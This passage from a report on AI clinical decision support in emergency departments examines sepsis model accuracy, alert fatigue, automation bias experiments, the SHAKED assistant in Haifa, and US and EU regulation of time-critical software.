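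### Counting patients or counting alerts

Because the software scores patients repeatedly, each patient has many chances to cause a false alarm. The median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Only 4% of scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were above the cut-off, but 17% of patients without sepsis had at least one score above it.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much the method of counting affects the results. They ran the second version of the model during 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area without showing clinicians the scores. When they used each patient's highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62 and there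 were 24 false alerts for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the software's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also go home sooner, so they have less time to trigger a false alarm. Hourly counting is closer to what a clinician experiences, although its results depend on how far ahead the researchers look.

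Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting reduced the area under the curve to 0.53, barely better than chance. Suppose a patient's fever triggers an alert at noon, and the physician finds no sepsis. If the patient deteriorates at 5 pm, software with an eight-hour mute sends no new alert until 8 pm.

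These results are for Epic's general version, and a locally trained one may do better. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 visits to their own hospitals, then ran it silently on 198,494 later visits at nine hospitals in Massachusetts. With an eight-hour horizon, its area under the curve was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The high figure for emergency departments partly reflects how many of their patients are plainly well. Over whole visits, the area under the curve was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. A physician needs little help to see that someone with a sprained ankle doesn't have sepsis. The model is much weaker among patients who look ill enough to admit, where the decision is harder.

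The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A hospital can therefore change its software's miss rate by changing its definition of sepsis.

### Learning from treatment that has already begun

Sepsis models can also look accurate because they detect what clinicians already suspect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 30 have sepsis, and physicians order antibiotics for 24 of them and for 60 other patients. Software that raised an alert whenever someone ordered antibiotics would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%, and 29% of its alerts would be correct. These figures compare well with those of Epic's second version, but physicians would learn nothing new from the alerts.

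The first version had a milder form of this problem because it used antibiotic orders as an input. According to Glauser (2025), in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, it sometimes raised an alert only after a clinician had ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on data from earlier in patients' care. Its accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% on data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) calls the 53% result no better than a coin toss. Epic replied that organisations using the model in other workflows had published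 evidence that it helps patients.

The second version depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture, the area under the curve fell by at most 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Clinicians often order lactate when they first suspect sepsis, so part of the model's apparent performance may still come from their suspicions.

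Using only early scores doesn't fix the problem with how sepsis is labelled. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised was counted as not having it. If the software flagged that patient, the researchers recorded a false alarm, even though such patients could benefit most from an alert.

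### Alert fatigue

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. When staff see many false alarms, they begin to dismiss alerts without checking them, which is called alert fatigue. Sensitivity in practice is the software's sensitivity multiplied by the share of true alarms that staff act on. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the software's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share that staff act on from 70% to 60%. Sensitivity in practice then falls from 56% to 54%.

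The most detailed figures on how clinicians respond come from a different sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, DC, area used it between 2018 and 2020. Its developers left antibiotics out of the inputs and set each hospital's cut-off to catch about 80% of its sepsis cases. A clinician who opened an alert could record whether the patient had sepsis. The tool screened 469,419 visits and flagged 6.7% of them.

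| Stage | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| All patients with sepsis | 9,805 |
| Flagged by the tool | 8,033 |
| Flagged, and a clinician recorded a judgement | about 7,600 |
| Flagged, and a clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 |

The software caught 82% of the patients, but clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 55%. Physicians who rejected an alert may still have treated the infection, so fewer than 45% of the patients may have gone without help. Clinicians were less likely to respond within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous day. They wrongly dismissed more alerts in the evening, at night, and when a patient lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis, though a worst-first check is meant to catch such unusual cases.

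When a clinician confirmed sepsis within three hours of the alert, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not respond, after adjustment for other differences. The alert may not have saved all of that time, because a physician who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it and would probably have ordered antibiotics sooner anyway. Responding within three hours, whether or not the clinician agreed, was associated with a smaller reduction of 1.12 hours. If the alerts caused the whole reduction, and delay has the effect on mortality that Dutta and colleagues cite, ordering antibiotics one to two hours sooner would lower deaths by perhaps 4% to 7% in relative terms.

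Other alerts have much less effect. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools for emergency departments, describes software that warned physicians when they ordered a scan of doubtful value. Each warning took them an average of 24 seconds, and the warnings changed 0.1% of all imaging orders. Alister Martin, an emergency physician in Boston, told Glauser that closing the pop-ups in a patient's record is "like a sword fight".

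### Setting the cut-off from staff time

A hospital can avoid much of this by first deciding how many alerts its staff can check properly. The number of alerts a day is

alerts = patients × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

Staff can test several cut-offs on their own past records and choose the lowest one that keeps the number of alerts within what they can check. For example, a department might see 200 patients a day, six of whom have sepsis. If a nurse has two hours a day for alerts and each takes five minutes, the nurse can check 24. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the nurse checks alerts in no particular order when there are more than 24.

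| Cut-off | Sepsis patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Total alerts | Sepsis patients whose alerts the nurse checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5.7 | 78 | 83 | 1.6 |
| Low | 4.9 | 37 | 42 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 3.6 | 19 | 23 | 3.6 |
| High | 2.4 | 8 | 10 | 2.4 |

At the most sensitive setting, the nurse reaches the fewest patients with sepsis, because false alarms take up most of the two hours. A low cut-off would do no harm if the nurse could always check the patients with the highest scores first, but alerts arrive one at a time, and a patient with sepsis can't wait until the end of the shift to be ranked.

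Staff capacity, like a shortage of beds, also sets how heavily a department weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Moving from the medium cut-off to the low one would flag 1.3 more patients with sepsis and 17 more without, or about 13 false alarms for each extra case. A department that considers a missed case more than 13 times as bad as a needless five-minute check should find more staff time and then lower the cut-off. Lowering it without the extra staff time would reach fewer patients.

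Real workloads can be much larger. At one cut-off, Dutta and colleagues' model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 8.7 patients for each case it caught. Across the nine hospitals, it would flag about 250 patients a day, 29 of them with sepsis. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 21 hours of staff time a day.

Hospitals can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. They might interrupt a physician for a very high score and add a patient with a moderate score to a list that a nurse reviews. Wong and colleagues suggest such a watchlist because it takes only four to eight alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis at some point in the hospital stay, compared with 21 to 35 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. A watchlist doesn't solve the problem in the emergency department, where a patient may need antibiotics within the hour.

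### Why heart attacks suit alerts better

An alert for a heart attack with ST-segment elevation has several advantages over one for sepsis. The finding is on a single tracing, so a cardiologist can confirm or reject it in seconds. A team is ready to open the blocked artery, and everyone knows whom to call. The software can also analyze the tracing before any treatment has begun, so its alert is less likely to reflect what a clinician already suspects.

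A sepsis alert, by contrast, requires further investigation. The nurse has to examine the patient and perhaps draw blood, the results take time, and a normal result may not rule out sepsis. Antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can also harm patients who don't need them.

Quick checks matter even when the detector is very accurate. In the study of triage ECGs described earlier, only 0.57% of patients had the ST-elevation pattern. Among 1,000 patients at that rate, a detector with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 99% would give about five true alarms and ten false ones. Glancing at fifteen tracings is little work for finding five heart attacks, especially in a department where technicians already interrupt physicians to read every ECG.

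Saleem and colleagues describe a hospital where a deep-learning system reads ECGs and sends alerts to physicians' smartphones. Liu and colleagues tested the system and reported its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The system scored 0.93 for heart attacks with ST-segment elevation but 0.70 for those without, which are much harder to see on an ECG.

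After the hospital introduced the system, the time from a patient's arrival to reopening the artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes. The time from the ECG to calling in the catheter team fell from 6.0 to 4.0 minutes. Since the alert mainly speeds up that call, most of the eight-minute gain may have come from other changes at the hospital. Deaths, further heart attacks and admissions for heart failure, taken together, did not fall significantly over the next year. This is unsurprising because the hospital was already fast and had little delay left to remove. A hospital that often takes two hours might gain more.

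An alert may not suit a condition even if it is dangerous and has an effective treatment. Fujimori and colleagues, another group in the review, built a model for aortic dissection and had 14 physicians in two Japanese emergency departments try it on invented cases. The model ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.90, but the physicians worried about alert fatigue. If 0.3% of patients with chest pain have a dissection, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would give 37 false alarms for each true one, and staff who followed every alert would send all of those patients for a CT scan.

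### Evidence from departments that use AI tools

Few studies have followed AI tools into daily use. Saleem and colleagues found 23 studies of AI decision support in emergency departments published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 20 that evaluated a tool, eight tested it live or prospectively, and seven used only old records. Of the 18 that described how a tool was introduced, three described a tool that reached full use in routine work. The search ended before the 2026 studies of Epic's second version, and none of the 23 studies involved a generative language model.

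Tools often did worse in use than in development. The accuracy of one model that predicted admissions from triage notes fell from 83% to 74%. For another system that helped physicians decide whether to admit patients with COVID-19, the area under the curve fell from 0.91 to 0.85 for one outcome and from 0.89 to 0.80 for the other. For an alert, such a decline means more false alarms or more missed patients at the same cut-off. Only three of the 20 studies mentioned updating the model.

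Saleem and colleagues conclude that adoption depends more on whether a tool fits into the electronic record and the staff's routine than on its accuracy alone. This is plausible, but they did not grade the quality of the studies, and developers may be more likely to write about tools that staff accepted.

There is even less evidence on patients' health. The review recommends trials in which departments introduce a tool in random order. The trials should count deaths among all patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis, because an alert can change who gets the diagnosis. Suppose 15 of 100 patients with sepsis die. An alert then leads physicians to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 mildly ill people, who now meet the definition of sepsis and all survive. The death rate among patients with sepsis falls from 15% to 10%, even though the alert hasn't saved anyone.

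## Physicians using AI under time pressure

A correct warning does not help a patient if the physician is too busy to take it in. Physicians in a hurry can also follow wrong advice because they have no time to check it. Designers have to guard against both problems, and measures that reduce one often increase the other.

### When physicians take in advice

Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, reviewed 83 studies of systems ranging from sepsis alerts to shared medical records. They divided a physician's work on a patient into a fast early phase, which relies on pattern recognition and memorised checklists, and a more deliberate phase, which begins once there is a working diagnosis. The table shows how often systems had the effect their designers wanted, counted by outcome measured.

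| Phase | Alerts that appear unasked | Tools the physician chooses to open |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| After a working diagnosis | 35 of 40 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. A physician meeting a new patient already has more to absorb than time allows, so an alert adds to the noise, and it often appears on a computer away from the bedside. Later the physician has less to take in, and an alert about a scan they have just ordered arrives as they are deciding. Physicians open a tool themselves when they feel they are missing something, which is common early and rare once they have made up their minds.

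Physicians need to think of dangerous conditions in the phase when they respond least to alerts, which is a problem for worst-first prompts. A tool that physicians must open themselves doesn't solve this, because a physician who has settled too early on a diagnosis of kidney stone doesn't feel uncertain and so has no reason to consult it.

Timing alone matters less than these numbers suggest. Most early alerts were meant to detect a condition such as sepsis from incomplete data, and researchers in several studies judged them by deaths or length of stay, which are hard to change. Most later alerts applied a simple rule to an order, and researchers judged them by whether physicians changed the order. Born and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and two cells of the table contain fewer than ten outcomes. They propose a trial that would randomly assign departments to receive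 the same guideline as an alert, as a database or not at all.

Three of the early alerts improved adherence to guidelines by asking for just one thing, such as a lactate test, a blood culture or a report to child services. Alerts that asked for several tests and consultations at once tended to fail. A useful prompt for the 71-year-old man with flank pain would therefore name the aneurysm and suggest an ultrasound of the aorta, because a list of 14 causes of abdominal pain would probably go unread.

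Designers could also have the AI wait for a better moment to interrupt, such as when results come back or when the physician starts to write the discharge. Discharge is the last chance to catch something the physician missed, but interruptions there can backfire. One study in the review tested a "hard stop" for clinicians who discharged patients without reviewing all their laboratory results. Once it was in place, more results came back after patients had left.

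### Information alone or with a recommendation

An AI assistant can just organise the facts for the physician, or it can also recommend what to do. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared the two in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians who treat injured patients. Each watched 12 simulated cases based on real injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, as a paramedic and an examiner would, and the clinician then had 30 more seconds to decide.

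In three cases the clinicians had no support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors, and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They told the clinicians that it could make mistakes but not how often.

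| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Clinicians without support were right about 56% of the time, little better than guessing, because the researchers had chosen borderline cases. With recommendations they were right about 65% of the time and took no longer to decide. The difference between recommendations and information alone could be due to chance, so the experiment did not show that recommendations work better.

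The recommendations probably caused only part of the improvement. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from right to wrong twice after an incorrect one. That net gain of 13 correct answers across 408 decisions is about a third of the gap between 56% and 65%. The display, the clinicians who waited for the recommendation before answering, and chance must account for the rest.

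About half of first answers came after the ambulance report and vital signs but before any examination findings. Recommendations that appear early enough to influence such decisions are based on less information. Mastrianni and colleagues see this trade-off between accuracy and time as a main barrier to using them in emergencies. They suggest that software could instead estimate how likely a missing result is to change the decision, how long it will take to arrive and how the patient might change in the meantime. Physicians make a similar judgment when deciding whether to wait for another test.

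### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of it, without enough checking. It was weak in the trauma experiment. When clinicians saw a recommendation, 65% of their decisions were right after correct advice and 51% after wrong advice. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of the advice being wrong, but only 102 decisions came with wrong advice, and in 31 of those the clinician never saw it.

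Clinicians rarely changed their answers after seeing a recommendation, which protected them from wrong advice but also kept them from benefiting from most of the correct advice. Of 31 answers that were right before a wrong recommendation appeared, 29 stayed right. Of 66 that were wrong before a correct recommendation appeared, 51 stayed wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe, since pathologists agreed more closely with wrong advice when they were short of time, but automation bias was not the main problem overall. Pathologists examine images rather than patients, so the result is only indirect evidence about how physicians use AI in a resuscitation room.

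Other experiments found much stronger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
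|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw each suggestion with the image, whereas most of the trauma clinicians had formed a view before the recommendation appeared. That difference may explain much of the gap between the results. The radiology experiment exaggerates the harm in normal use, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. If the same drop applied to a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, inexperienced readers' overall accuracy would fall by three percentage points. However, readers who rarely see an error may become less likely to notice one.

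*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which correct advice made 223 health professionals ten times as likely to decide accurately, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The "ten times" must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. The review adds that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. A suggested sepsis diagnosis, for example, is much harder to check in a minute than a suggested ST-elevation.

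AI advice affects inexperienced physicians most, improving their decisions when it is correct and worsening them when it is wrong. It can also help experienced physicians. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI assistance improved emergency specialists' results on subtle cases of air around the lung by 42.6 points.

### Whether to commit before seeing the advice

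One proposed remedy is for physicians to form their own view before consulting AI. In *First Interpret It Yourselves, Then Turn to AI*, on the Israeli news site ynet, Or Hadar (2026) describes this as a new instruction to physicians. Senior figures at the conference Hadar covered worried that trainees would lose their skills and that physicians would approve the AI's conclusions without scrutiny.

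Physicians who commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation are less likely to copy its errors. But Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which people who committed first accepted less AI advice, whether or not it was right, and found such systems less useful. In another experiment they cite, people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those who saw it after giving their own answer, and were about as accurate. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to physicians.

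Physicians can also fail to use available help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. A rule that strengthens attachment to a first impression could make this problem worse.

The worst-first principle suggests that an AI assistant should treat warnings and reassurance differently. If the assistant raises an unfounded concern about dissection before the physician has formed a view, the physician usually asks a few questions and checks the pulses, but an unfounded suggestion of a strained muscle may lead the physician to stop searching for other causes. An assistant could therefore warn of a danger at any time and offer reassurance only after the physician has recorded a differential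 diagnosis. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement.

An assistant that warns physicians about possible dangers has two weaknesses. A physician who fixes on the suggested danger can overlook a different one, such as a dissection that looks like a heart attack. Physicians would also learn that the assistant warns about danger, and start to read the absence of a warning as reassurance. The assistant could reduce this effect by listing what it could not assess, for example because an ECG is missing. Mastrianni and colleagues similarly suggest showing physicians which information is missing, because their own display did not.

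Committing first may also preserve skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a language model as an answer engine may get worse at setting priorities among life-threatening conditions. The concern is plausible but rests mostly on opinion papers and surveys. A teaching hospital could reasonably ask residents to commit first on stable patients, where a minute's delay does no harm, and drop the rule in a resuscitation.

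### SHAKED in Haifa

Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, uses SHAKED, one of the few language-model assistants in daily use in an emergency department. It combines several language models. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), SHAKED compares a patient's history, symptoms and laboratory results with similar cases, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and ranks patients for scans. It also sends alerts about patients who may deteriorate and answers physicians' questions about a patient's record. Physicians review each recommendation and remain responsible for the decision.

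Two accounts of its effects came out in 2026. The hospital's developers described their results to journalists in July, and *Nature Medicine* published a four-week pilot in August. The pilot's figures below come from *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's summary of the paper.

| | Pilot study | Hospital's account |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with SHAKED | Adult and children's departments over six months |
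| Time in the department | 4.9 hours in both units | Admission one hour faster |
| Specialist consultations | 9.4 minutes shorter (p = 0.077) | Wait 25 minutes shorter |
| Safety | No adverse events; 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate | Three cases in which SHAKED helped |
| Use by physicians | Fell from 68% to 30% | No figure |

The two accounts could both be right about admission. If a quarter of patients were admitted and each saved an hour, the average stay would fall by 15 minutes, which a pilot of this size could miss. The accounts are harder to reconcile on consultations, because the pilot's p value implies a confidence interval from roughly 20 minutes saved to one minute lost, and a saving of 25 minutes lies outside it. The hospital's figures could come from a later, better version of the tool, or from a before-and-after comparison in which other things also changed. Since the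 hospital did not describe its method, the pilot deserves more weight.

The registry entry for Rambam's evaluation, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), lists the pilot as an observational study, so physicians and patients in the two units may have differed. It was led by Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED. The safety result is only mildly reassuring. If about half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, seeing no adverse events is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 190. One inappropriate output in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and an output that reviewers judged appropriate may still have missed a dangerous condition.

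Yesil blames the falling use on tiredness. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the software by 28%. At that rate, a physician who opened it for two in three patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in three after four hours and one in eight after eight. But tiredness within a shift can't explain a decline over four weeks, because shifts were presumably no longer in the last week than in the first. Physicians may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, or decided that they rarely learned anything new from the advice.

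The pattern within a shift is still worrying, because physicians get less help when they may need it most. Croskerry suspects that physicians play the odds more when tired, and clinicians in the study of TREWS, the sepsis tool, wrongly dismissed more alerts at night. The odds that physicians used SHAKED were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, which fits Born and colleagues' finding that physicians welcome advice about a specific order.

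Use does not always decline. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a language-model tool at 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, and use rose in nearly every clinic over three months. The work there is less urgent than in an emergency department, and clinicians may have fewer specialists to ask.

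The hospital's three cases show what a good warning can do. In one, blood tests from a 13-year-old with muscle pain pointed to dangerously low potassium, and SHAKED alerted the physicians, who treated it at once. In another, SHAKED linked a baby's broken thigh to an earlier injury, which raised suspicion of abuse. Each warning named one danger and drew on facts a busy physician could overlook.

In the remaining case, a young woman came in with sudden paralysis on one side of her face, and the team was preparing for a stroke. SHAKED pointed out a dental procedure two weeks earlier, and a specialist diagnosed a gum infection. American Friends of Rambam's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) counts the avoided emergency CT scan as a benefit. The diagnosis was right, but the advice steered physicians away from the more dangerous explanation, and a wrong suggestion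 of that kind could make a stroke patient miss the chance of treatment. Three successes chosen by the hospital can't show how often such mistakes happen.

Shelly also worries about the effect on physicians. Tal Shahaf (2026) reports on ynet, in *"Humans Make More Mistakes"*, that Shelly believes people make far more mistakes than such systems do, but that long reliance on the systems erodes judgement, as navigation apps have eroded drivers' sense of direction. He wants the software to deliberately leave gaps in the reasoning for the physician to fill. Filling these gaps takes time on a busy shift, though, and the pilot suggests that tired physicians would stop opening the software.

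### What the law says about time-critical software

US law exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The third requires the software to support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. The fourth requires that the clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in guidance, and software outside the exemption usually needs FDA authorisation before sale.

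The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion. The agency issued a new version on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment or mentioning AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A revised version replaced it on 29 January (Chen, 2026, *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*). The new guidance moves the concern about time pressure to the fourth criterion, because a clinician who must decide immediately may have no chance to review the basis for the advice.

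Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance has changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes the FDA as retreating from its position on both time pressure and automation bias, which would let more software avoid regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* agrees, noting that several of the FDA's examples still treat software for time-critical use as a device. National Law Review adds that the old wording remains in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Covington's reading is more convincing because both the examples and the new fourth criterion support it.

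The FDA has still not defined "time-critical". An alert for a blocked artery clearly qualifies, but a tool that suggests diagnoses for a stable patient with chest pain may not, even though some of these patients have a dissection. A developer could describe a tool as meant for unhurried use and sell it to hospitals where doctors always use it under time pressure. The guidance also covers only software for professionals, so it leaves open how the FDA will treat a consumer chatbot that gives triage advice.

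Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and points out that physicians routinely make urgent decisions. The citation is old, but the mammography and pathology experiments support the concern. Physicians' experience of making quick decisions doesn't show that they can also check an AI's output quickly.

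The European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, along with software that ranks emergency calls. A triage tool is therefore normally high-risk no matter how much time the nurse has. Its provider must manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

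The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as triage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A hospital installing a triage tool has to work out which timetable applies to the tool, because one product can fall into both groups.

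### Whether a hurried physician is a real safeguard

Under US law, a review does not count if the clinician has no time to carry it out. EU law requires AI providers and hospitals to make review possible. Both are based on the assumption that patients are safer when a physician checks the AI's advice.

There are good reasons to keep a physician involved in the decision. The physician can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may not be in the record. In the trauma experiment, clinicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when the AI gave a wrong one. A physician can also dismiss false alarms before they lead to needless scans. Finally, someone has to answer to the patient for the decision.

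The first objection is that when software misses an emergency, it often produces nothing to review. Suppose 1,000 patients have an emergency, and a physician without AI misses 20% of them while the AI misses 10%. The table uses invented figures to show how two kinds of review would change the result.

| Who decides | Correct warnings acted on | AI's misses that the physician catches | Emergencies missed |
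|---|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | – | – | 200 |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Physician who reviews carefully | 98% | 80% | 38 |
| Physician who reviews in a hurry | 85% | 30% | 205 |

A physician who reviews the AI's output carefully misses fewer cases than either the physician or the AI alone. Hurried review misses more than the AI alone, because the physician dismisses some correct warnings and assumes patients are fine when the AI gives no warning. The 85% figure is not obviously pessimistic, since clinicians confirmed sepsis in only about two thirds of the sepsis patients TREWS flagged. However, the table counts only misses, and a hurried physician might still prevent many needless scans.

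Fear of liability can make physicians less willing to overrule an AI. Clinicians in the trauma study feared legal consequences if they ignored a recommendation and turned out to be wrong, and one surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that physicians can then lose authority to the AI while remaining responsible for the decision. They want hospitals to set clear policies on who is liable. A policy that protected physicians only when they followed the AI would discourage them from correcting its mistakes, which is the main reason to have a reviewer.

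Some hospitals have kept the human check but moved it to a different team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of software that predicted when ward patients would deteriorate and called the rapid response team directly, without waiting for ward staff to decide. The hospital recorded more calls and fewer deaths, though other changes could have contributed. The design is sensible because the alert goes to a team whose job is to examine the patient, rather than to a busy clinician who might dismiss it.

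Acting on an alarm before a physician reviews it works when the first response is an examination that does little harm if the alarm is false, and when a team is free to carry it out. This makes it suitable for sending someone to a bedside, repeating an ECG or moving a patient up the queue. It is much less suitable for giving a clot-dissolving drug or discharging a patient, because an error can kill the patient before anyone corrects it. Worst-first reasoning therefore supports letting software start low-risk checks without approval, while requiring a physician with enough time to approve any decision that ends the search for danger.

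Hospitals can measure whether physicians' review of AI advice works. One recommended measure is how often physicians ignore or override a tool's output, but a physician who overrides 30% of warnings may be catching errors or making them. A hospital would need to compare a sample of accepted and rejected advice with what later happened to the patients, separately for the first and last hours of a shift. It should also follow patients for whom the software raised no warning, because those cases leave no record of a physician deciding to trust it.
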